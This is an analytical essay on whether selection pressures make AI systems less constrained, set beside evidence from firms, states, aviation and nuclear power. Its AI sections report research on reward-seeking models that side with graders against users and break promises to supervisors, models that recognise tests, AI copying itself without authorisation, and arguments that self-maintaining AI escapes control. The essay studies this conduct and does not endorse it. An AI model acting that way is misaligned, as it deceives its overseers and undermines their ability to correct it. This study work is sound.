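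Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is less Darwinian because lineages share improvements. Müller and colleagues find this sharing alarming, because a system could adopt useful code from elsewhere without waiting for a lucky mutation. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Both observations are correct. A population can be a marginal case of natural selection and still adapt quickly, so its place on Godfrey-Smith's range is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

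Boudry welcomed much of the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He agreed that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN summary cites rabies, a simple virus that evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals. In a commentary for PNAS, Boudry also accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the paper's assessment of how close we are to it "overstated".

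In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such testing easily misses rare failures. A system that fails disastrously in one task out of a million has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a disaster. If people then give it a million tasks a day, they should expect about one disaster a day.

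On timing, they cite findings that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation. They say this ability did not evolve, but that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone does not show how close the scenario is, because sustained evolution would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough to compete.

The rest of the reply is about what to do under uncertainty. It quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues infer that society must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes well beyond the declaration, which still requires comparing a measure's cost with its effect. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees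 with Hendrycks's, but they rely on his arguments, so the agreement adds little independent evidence.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI Needs Operational Risk Thresholds*, a third contribution to the exchange, try to turn the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into something regulators can check. They propose assessing an AI system together with the software and tools around it for five properties:

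- it can copy itself or start new instances without help;
- its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- it can change these, for example by rewriting its instructions or merging with another model;
- something selects among the variants, such as benchmark scores, sales or success at avoiding detection;
- it has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

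As an example of why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, a research system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single continuous run. They want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, like a breeder's pedigrees, and to give agents revocable digital signatures. They also say agents should not be able to rent computing power or deploy themselves without supervision.

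These proposals would make it easier to tell when a system was leaving human control. But Rana and Singh set no numerical threshold for any of the five properties, and some are already common. For example, almost every commercial AI system faces selection by benchmarks and sales. An assessment would be most informative if it checked for unsupervised copying and for all five properties occurring together, because a system with only some of them could not sustain its own evolution.

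### Selection inside training

The engineer Eric Drexler raises another doubt about the comparison with animals. Whole organisms struggle to survive and reproduce, which is why nearly all of them protect themselves. AI training instead selects parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, and developers also select the procedures that produce good parameters. Training keeps parameters that score well, so it creates no direct pressure towards self-preservation unless the score rewards staying switched on.

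This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will have animal instincts. But training can still make some habits of behaviour more common than others, and researchers can now predict part of this process. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict what reinforcement learning will do to a language model that has already learned to imitate good examples. The prediction uses how common a behaviour is at the start and how much its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. For the reward itself, the equation is

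dR/dt = κη × σ_R.

Here R is the average reward, t is training time, κη is a constant for the training method, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards for different answers to the same prompt. Selection slows down as it uses up this variation. If half of the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, σ_R is 0.5. If 95% earn 1, σ_R is about 0.22, so improvement is less than half as fast.

The Beam researchers fitted the constant to a single run, then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They also accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. This is evidence for Boudry and Friederich's view, since trainers who changed what they rewarded got the change in behaviour they expected. This evidence is less helpful for misbehaviour that trainers cannot recognise and score.

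Retraining counts as correction at the level of a population of AI systems, but it works by selection inside each system. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, selection among answers accounts for all of the change in a trait. Retraining can therefore spread unwanted traits that accompany the reward, a side effect they found in the simulation.

One such trait is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing it. The grader is usually an automated process that scores a model's answers. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by a researcher at Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The boat that circled its targets was hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model may avoid cheating on a programming test only because it expects the grader to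 catch it. That model is seeking reward, but it behaves as its designers intended.

Because of cases like this, ordinary tests cannot reliably detect reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to their supervisor. A model that acted only on its developers' wishes would do what the leadership valued in both cases, whereas a reward-seeker would do what the grader rewarded.

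They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, which made it more honest when it thought the grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more often with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each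 other, the results changed little during training, which suggests that the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

In an experiment with a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. One limit of the method is that some models recognised the set-up as a test and sided with users because they thought the real graders would reward that.

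Selection can favour reward-seeking even when graders are usually right. Suppose a grader rewards what its developers intend in 95% of tasks. A sincere model earns a reward in those tasks, while a perfect reward-seeker earns one in every task. If each behaviour spreads in proportion to its rewards, reward-seeking would grow from 1% to about 12% in fifty rounds and 63% in a hundred. If the grader never made a mistake, both would earn the same rewards and selection would favour neither.

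In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo Research published a formal account of training pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, that covers traits of any kind. They checked it against several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

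Suppose 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while a habit of pleasing the grader can get all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each time its starting frequency falls tenfold, the variety required rises by a roughly constant factor.

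Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR Make Olmo a Reward Seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but nobody has yet shown which differences matter.

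Reward-seeking also differs from the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts. A reward-seeker does what its breeders reward, and in that sense it is well domesticated. The danger is that it may behave differently when nobody is grading it or when the grader is easy to fool. Even if people control which systems survive, they can still produce systems that aim only to score well on the test.

### Would self-maintaining AI escape control in the end?

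Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, and the philosopher Forrest Landry make the strongest claim of inevitability, arguing that no method of control could keep sufficiently autonomous AI safe for ever. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, concerns machinery that can maintain itself and produce its own parts. The parts will vary, and those whose effects on their surroundings help them last and multiply will become more common. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies, so over time the machinery would change the environment to suit itself, until people could no longer live in it.

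Ellen and Landry argue that giving the machinery good goals would not prevent this, because selection would also act on side effects that nobody had chosen. A control system would have to detect, predict and correct every harmful side effect, and they argue that the machinery's interactions with the world would always be too complex for that.

This step assumes that the control system must do more than safety requires. A thermostat cannot predict every movement of air in a room, but it can keep the temperature within a safe range. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that highly intelligent systems would let a blind process shape them when they could plan their own development. If they are right, blind selection would not shape such systems, but people would still be at risk from any with hostile plans.

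Even if Ellen and Landry are right that control must eventually fail, their argument does not establish when. Suppose harmful variants begin as one part in a million, and correction removes nearly all of their advantage, so they outgrow the others by 0.01% per generation. They would need about 138,000 generations to make up half of the total. That would take nearly 380 years at one generation a day, or 138,000 years at one a year. With a 10% advantage, they would need only 145 generations, or less than five months at one generation a day.

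## Do markets and wars remove the more constrained firms and states?

The historical record of firms and states is evidence of how strongly selection acts on them. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether markets eliminate every firm that fails to maximise its profits. If they do, no firm can keep a constraint that costs it money. Some scholars of international relations similarly argue that competition between states eliminates those that neglect their own power.

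### Must a firm maximise profits to survive?

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that managers cannot maximise profits even if they want to, because every option has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows which will occur. But whatever managers try, markets still select the profitable firms. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where people would still be driving later. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

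In Alchian's account, a firm must make a profit to survive, but not the largest profit possible, and it competes with its actual rivals rather than with perfect ones. He compares this to a race, which the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". A constraint can therefore last if it reduces a firm's profits without eliminating them, as the filters on Alexander's lake did at first.

Alchian also warned against inferring too much from survival. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the players are level again. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days, and an observer might mistake the leaders' luck for skill. Similarly, a ruthless company that has prospered for a century is weak evidence that ruthlessness helps companies succeed, unless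 we know how many ruthless companies failed.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, just as they could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player calculated every angle. A firm's behaviour might result from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but the firm would prosper and expand if it acted as a maximiser would. Otherwise it would lose resources and could survive only with outside money.

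Sidney Winter examined this argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), using simple models of an industry in which firms followed different rules. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. One problem is heredity, because a firm's growth spreads good behaviour only if the behaviour persists as the firm expands. A firm that makes the best choice by chance this year will have more money next year, but it may then choose badly.

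Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) treats firms' routines, their established ways of producing, pricing and investing, as a form of heredity. Firms sometimes search for better routines, and more profitable firms tend to drive out others, but the industry need not settle into the state that standard theory predicts. Nelson and Winter also noted that the most profitable routine may change with market conditions. Selection could therefore remove a firm whose routine would have been the most profitable once weaker rivals had gone.

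Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out when Friedman's claim holds. In their first model, each firm has one owner and can grow only by reinvesting its earnings. Profit maximisers drive out firms that consistently earn lower returns, provided that the owners are equally patient and that the less profitable firms don't benefit from increasing returns to investment. More generally, an owner's long-run success depends on the product

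β × R,

where R is what a unit of money invested in the firm yields a year later, and β is the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. A patient owner has a higher β and reinvests more.

Suppose one owner accepts a constraint and earns 8% a year, with a β of 0.97, while a rival without the constraint earns 10% with a β of 0.95. The products are 1.08 × 0.97 = 1.048 for the constrained owner and 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 for the rival. If nothing changed, the constrained owner would eventually hold nearly all the capital, though this would take centuries because the figures are so close. Greater patience can therefore offset a constraint, but only one that reduces returns fairly little.

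Blume and Easley then allow people to invest in other people's firms. If all investors correctly foresee each firm's profits, nobody funds a firm that fails to maximise them, so such firms never operate and there are none for selection to remove. If some investors are mistaken, they may keep less profitable firms alive indefinitely, and in some cases these investors grow richer. In Friedman's terms, the mistaken investors are a source of outside money, and donors and governments can provide the same support deliberately.

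### How strong is selection among firms?

Productivity differs widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that markets do not quickly remove all but the best. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one. Part of the gap reflects measurement errors and price differences, and less productive plants do close more often. But if a plant can stay open while producing half as much as a rival from the same inputs, a safety test that adds a few per cent to its costs need not put it out of business.

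Economists also measure how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from weak firms being replaced and how much comes from surviving firms improving. Their method closely resembles the Price equation. If the trait z is a firm's productivity and its fitness w is the factor by which its market share changes (zero for a firm that closes), the selection term, Cov(w, z), is the gain from market share moving to firms that were already more productive. The other term, E(w Δz), is the improvement inside surviving firms, weighted by their new market shares.

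For example, suppose two firms each have half of a market, one with a productivity of 100 and the other 120, so the average is 110. A year later, the first has improved to 104 but its share has fallen to 45%, while the second has improved to 122 and its share has risen to 55%. The new average is 0.45 × 104 + 0.55 × 122 = 113.9. Selection contributed 0.05 × (120 − 100) = 1.0 of the 3.9 increase, and improvement contributed 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.9.

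Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan split the growth of American manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987 in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001).

| Source of growth | Share of total | Part of the Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving plants improved, counted at their old market shares | 48% | Change within firms |
| Plants that improved also gained market share | 34% | Change within firms |
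| Market share moved between surviving plants that differed at the start | −8% | Selection |
| New plants opened and old ones closed | 26% | Closures are selection; new plants need an extra term |

By this accounting, 82% of the growth came from change inside surviving plants. That figure understates the role of the market, because the 34% may include plants that grew as a reward for improving. Still, if constraints changed in the same way as productivity, most of the change would come from managers of surviving firms, who would drop constraints because they had an incentive to or saw others do so. Relatively little would come from bankruptcies. This is only slightly reassuring, because incentives and imitation can act faster than bankruptcy, though regulators can also change incentives quickly.

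Selection is much stronger in some industries. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan later found that almost all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. National chains opened many of the new shops.

Market selection also acts unevenly on firms of different sizes. Jovanovic (1982), in *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*, explains why small firms both grow faster and fail more often than large ones. In this model, founders learn how efficient their firms are only by running them. The efficient firms then grow, and the inefficient ones shrink and close. Large firms may also be protected for reasons unrelated to efficiency. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, describes a theory by William Barnett in which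 institutional advantages keep large organisations alive even when they are weak competitors. It also describes models in which competition takes a very long time to settle, and in which a weaker strategy survives because it became established early.

Markets sometimes remove efficient firms. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, cites research by Kiyohiko Nishimura, Takanobu Nakajima and Kozo Kiyota on Japanese firms between 1994 and 1998. They found that during the banking crisis of 1996–97, efficient firms left the market while inefficient ones survived, mainly among recent entrants. Friedman could reply that the survivors had money from outside. That reply defends his principle, but it makes survival depend on access to credit.

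### What does selection among firms favour?

None of these productivity studies measures how constrained a firm is, and the more productive firms need not be the less constrained ones.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson came closer to identifying what markets reward in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied American makers of nearly uniform goods, such as concrete and block ice, for which they could separate each plant's output from its prices. Efficient plants were more likely to survive, but so were plants that faced strong demand, and differences in demand mattered more. Demand may be strong because a firm is reliable, misleads its customers or has a good location. The study is therefore evidence that customers influence which firms survive, but not that they reward good conduct.

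Friedman hypothesized that competition would remove one harmful preference, racial prejudice in hiring. An employer who rejects good workers because of their race loses profits, so he suggested that the amount of discrimination in a competitive industry should have little to do with what employers themselves believe. He made an exception for industries in which customers or fellow workers are prejudiced, since an employer there may lose money by not discriminating. If he is right, competition works against preferences that lose money, whether or not they are good. It could remove a racist hiring policy and a generous pension scheme for the same reason, and it could preserve either one if customers wanted it.

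American hospitals show that a constrained type of organisation can survive alongside less constrained rivals. A non-profit hospital can earn a surplus but cannot pay it out to owners. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, note that for-profit firms run fewer than a third of hospitals. Non-profits get help, including exemption from most taxes. The ban on paying out profits may also win them trust. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that customers who cannot judge a service may prefer a provider with less to gain from cheating them.

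However, organisations with a more constrained legal form may still behave like their competitors. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan studied a Californian programme that made it more profitable for hospitals to treat poor patients. Private non-profit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones, and Duggan concluded that they were no more altruistic. They were still barred from distributing profits, but this did not stop them from pursuing profits. This supports one part of the general argument, that constrained competitors survive by behaving like the rest.

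Nursing homes are a harder case for Hansmann's theory. Their patients are often frail or confused and cannot easily judge the care, so a trustworthy form of ownership should especially appeal to them. Yet about 70% of American nursing homes are for-profit. A constraint cannot attract customers who don't notice it or cannot act on it, and Gupta and colleagues point to two possible reasons why good care attracts so little business: patients tend to go to the nearest home, and published quality ratings have little or no effect on demand.

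### When profit pressure harmed patients

Gupta and colleagues studied how patients fared after private-equity firms bought nursing homes. Such firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The study covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. It followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Because all the homes were for-profit, the study compares stronger and weaker profit incentives rather than businesses and charities.

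The researchers compared homes before and after a private-equity purchase with homes that private-equity firms had not bought. Deaths during the stay or the following 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average rate. But the purchased homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used patients' distance from the homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so those living slightly closer to a private-equity home were more likely to go there. Living closer was unrelated to the health risks that the researchers could observe. With this correction, going to a private-equity home raised the death rate by 11%, or very roughly one to two extra deaths for every hundred patients.

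Other changes fit this result. Hours worked by nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, fell by 3% per patient-day, and quality ratings declined. Interest payments more than tripled. However, the homes employed more registered nurses for high-risk patients, and some patients may have benefited slightly. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study, estimated that mortality rose by 10% and that 20,150 lives were lost over twelve years.

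This is strong evidence that a sharper profit motive can harm people who cannot judge what they are getting. The less constrained owners also spread quickly. Private equity's share of skilled nursing facilities rose from under 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). The funds spread mainly by buying existing homes, which does not require any home to fail. Gupta and colleagues caution that they could not fully account for how buyers chose their targets. They also describe a smaller study of five Ohio chains, by Sean Shicun Huang and John Bowblis, that found little evidence of worse care but did not examine deaths.

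It is less clear that competition caused the harm. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta, who found that private-equity ownership increased nurse staffing in more competitive local markets and reduced it in markets that a few homes dominated. If competition favoured less constrained firms, we would expect the opposite. This may be because homes with many rivals must attract patients, while homes with few rivals can cut staff without losing them. The declines in quality were also concentrated in homes that received an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where the patient was not the one paying. The harm may have come from a strong profit motive combined with weak competition and a payer that did not reward good care.

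The evidence on firms therefore supports the general argument only under some conditions. Markets put costly practices at a disadvantage, which can be severe where customers cannot tell what they are buying. But many firms survive with profits well below the highest possible, and whether a constraint is costly depends on customers, owners and those who pay.

### Do wars remove states that hold back?

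In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No higher authority protects states, so each must look after itself. States that do this badly fail to prosper and expose themselves to danger, and others learn from their example. Waltz expected competition to make states more alike. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, for instance, the other major continental powers and Japan copied its military staff system.

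Waltz's theory is mostly about incentives and imitation. He observed that few states die, whereas many firms do. His example concerns military organisation, and a state could adopt a Prussian general staff without adopting Prussia's aims or its treatment of conquered territory. Alexander Wendt later replied that the lack of a world government does not by itself force states to treat one another as threats.

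In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted how often states die. She defines death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, which includes annexation and colonisation. Of 207 states that had existed since 1816, 66 (about 32%) had died, 50 of them violently. This makes selection among states possible, but losing a third of states over nearly two centuries is slow compared with business, where about half of new American firms close within five years.

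Which states die matters more than how many. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory first, so both have a reason to seize it. Poland was a buffer state when Germany and the Soviet Union divided it in 1939. A state can't give up its location as it could a policy, and other states can't copy it. If state death depends largely on geography, it does little to make the surviving states less constrained.

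The number of states that died violently also fell sharply after 1945, although many new states were small and weak. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. When Iraq ignored this constraint and annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove its army out within seven months. Fazal argues that the norm also led powerful states to replace other countries' governments more often, because they could no longer annex those countries. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a norm may not stop a large state from attempting conquest.

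A defender of the general argument could reply that the norm survived because the strongest state backed it, and that a stronger rival without such scruples could end it. That may be true, but it would mean that the outcome depends on which states are powerful and what they want. The record since 1945, a period in which military technology advanced quickly, already rules out the claim that competition between states must always reward the least constrained.

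Competition can put strong pressure on states even when few of them die, since a state may change course to survive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe addressed this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which asks when technology develops along a path that people cannot easily change. He argues that no general answer holds. Historians who look closely at one invention usually find that people had real choices about its design and use. Over longer periods and across many societies, those choices may matter less, because groups that adopt a militarily or economically superior technology outgrow, conquer or frighten the others. Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. The spread of farming is a plausible example on the longest timescale.

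On this account, the strength of competition and the size of the advantage both matter. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns illustrates both. From the seventeenth century the government tightly controlled gun-making, and the country largely stopped developing guns, although Japanese armies had used them in great numbers a few decades earlier. The shoguns had ended the civil wars at home and faced no serious threat of invasion, so this restraint put them at little disadvantage, and it lasted for about two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a new government with a modern army and navy.

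The Japanese case supports both halves of Dafoe's theory. For generations, while competition was weak, Japan kept a restraint that reduced its power, and it dropped the restraint quickly when stronger rivals appeared. The theory predicts less about restraints that leave a state's power intact. A state that falls far behind in weapons or industry may have to catch up, but it can often do so while keeping its own laws on how the new technology is made and used. Proponents who apply the general argument to a particular constraint, such as a safety test, need to show that the constraint would weaken a state enough for a rival to exploit.

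## Does competition make dangerous technology less safe?

Safety measures are the constraints that matter most to writers on AI risk, and Hendrycks argues that competition has been eroding them for decades. He starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Each component had a specific job, and mathematical theory guaranteed that it would work correctly.

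In the 2010s developers turned to deep learning, in which a network learns from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Unlike Deep Blue, the same program could also learn Go, but nobody could tell from its code why it made a move. Large language models then picked up arithmetic and programming from text without anyone planning it. They also picked up dangerous knowledge. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, although OpenAI had tried to make it refuse. Hendrycks observes that researchers now talk about "steering" AI systems, where they used to talk about "designing" them, and he blames "the competition to develop the most innovative and impressive models".

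AI systems have become harder to understand, but competition may not be the reason. Decades of work on rule-based programs never produced one that could write fluent prose on whatever subject it was given, so a laboratory without rivals would have had much the same reason to switch to deep learning. To show that competition was responsible, Hendrycks would need cases in which developers gave up a safety property that they could have kept with little loss of performance. Competition may still have affected the pace, since a laboratory without rivals could have studied each model for longer before releasing it.

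A useful property can disappear without anyone selecting against it, as accuracy did when Pilgrim and colleagues penalised their agents for using tokens. Accuracy and token use were correlated even in the control group, where nothing selected for either. Similarly, selecting AI designs for performance would have produced opaque ones, whether the selection was made by a market, a government or a curious academic, because the best-performing designs happened to be opaque.

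In his appendix, Hendrycks writes that choosing an AI system for its competitiveness "is easily interpreted as natural selection", and that nearly all industrial AI development fits this description. Defining natural selection this broadly makes his claim hard to test, because any decision to adopt a more capable design would count as an effect of competition.

Transparency is also different from safety. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess. Early airliners were much simpler than modern jets and easier to inspect, but they killed a far larger share of their passengers. Developers now train models to refuse dangerous requests, a constraint Deep Blue never needed.

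### Rival airlines and safer flights

Boudry and Friederich's main counterexample is aviation. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a risk about 39 times lower.

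Boudry and Friederich credit safer air travel to better engineering, regulation and passengers' demand for safety. Airlines publicise their safety records, and a disaster can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also accepts that flying has become safer. He cites a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years and recommends regulating AI in a similar way. The two sides therefore disagree less about aviation than about whether AI will get comparable rules.

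Airline deregulation in the United States provides a rough test of how competition affects safety. Until 1978 the federal government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Congress then removed those controls, which made price competition much fiercer, but kept the safety rules. The accident rate continued to fall. But in *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Financial pressure apparently reduced safety at some airlines, while regulation and better technology improved it across the industry.

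The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear recent case of competition making an aircraft more dangerous. In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a large order from American Airlines to Airbus, which had a more fuel-efficient model. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

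A 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee found that pressure to compete with Airbus had affected Boeing's decisions on cost and schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software. Boeing employees had done much of the checking for the Federal Aviation Administration.

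Regulators grounded the aircraft for about twenty months in the United States, which cost Boeing some $20 billion. The market and the law did punish the company, but only after the second crash. Passengers could not have punished it earlier, because few know which model they are boarding and none could have inspected the software. Still, Barnett and Reig Torra's figures for 2018 to 2022 include both crashes, so the failure interrupted the long improvement in safety but did not reverse it.

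### Nuclear power, with and without a market

Boudry and Friederich also point to nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy even though some early critics expected rival suppliers to cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Boudry and Friederich rely partly on 2007 estimates by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, which put coal power in Europe at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and nuclear power at less than 0.1.

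The risk of a severe accident is harder to measure. American regulators expect a reactor's chance of core damage to be at most about one in 10,000 per year, and designers of the newest reactors claim one in a million or less. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At least five had suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one for every 2,900 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were old designs, but the gap is a reason to question the calculated figures.

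Nuclear power is a weaker test of competition than aviation. For most of the industry's history, state companies or utilities with a local monopoly owned the reactors, and regulators let them pass their costs on to customers. They had little reason to fear that a careless rival would undercut them. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor and had no commercial rival, so the accident there shows that a lack of competition does not guarantee safety.

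A better test came when several American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and utilities sold many reactors to companies that earned only the market price for their power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under the old system. It found no evidence that safety got worse, and on some measures safety improved. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had a financial reason to prevent faults. The same federal regulator also continued to oversee safety.

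Competition between energy sources may have had a worse effect. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think safety rules became so strict that they held nuclear power back. Its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, while coal, which kills far more people, remains the largest source. Cheap gas, construction delays and public opposition contributed to this decline. But if safety rules did too, a constrained technology became safer and lost market share to a less constrained one, as the general argument predicts.

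### Why AI may be harder to make safe

Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. First, AI has a wider range of uses. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways, such as losing its coolant, and engineers can work through them one by one. AI could cause harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, by concentrating political power, by seizing computing resources or in ways nobody has listed yet. Second, engineers understand why a reactor or a wing behaves as it does, but they often cannot explain or predict what a deep learning system will do.

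Boudry and Friederich do not think that either difference would make AI systems selfish. Because AI has so many uses, they expect people to test and regulate it against many different criteria, all of which would act as selection pressures. They may be right, but a system can be dangerous without being selfish. The software on the 737 MAX had no goals of its own, yet it contributed to two fatal crashes.

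A third difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. The people who die in a plane crash are mostly the airline's customers, so customers have a reason to demand safety. When a firm uses AI to write misleading advertisements or political messages, much of the harm falls on other people.

### El and Zou's simulated markets

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University studied this situation in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which they named after Alexander's essay. They trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less honest.

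El and Zou tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods based on their Amazon descriptions, campaign speeches based on the biographies of real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were told to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

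For each training item, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of twenty simulated people chose the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all twenty from short biographies, some of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou compared two methods of training:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other message.
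- In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience had thought of the two messages.

They then set each trained model against its original version on new items. They used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, which generally produced the larger gains. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the contests.

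| Task | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen 0.5, Llama 5.9 | Misrepresents the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen 3.0, Llama 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | As above | Populist language | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
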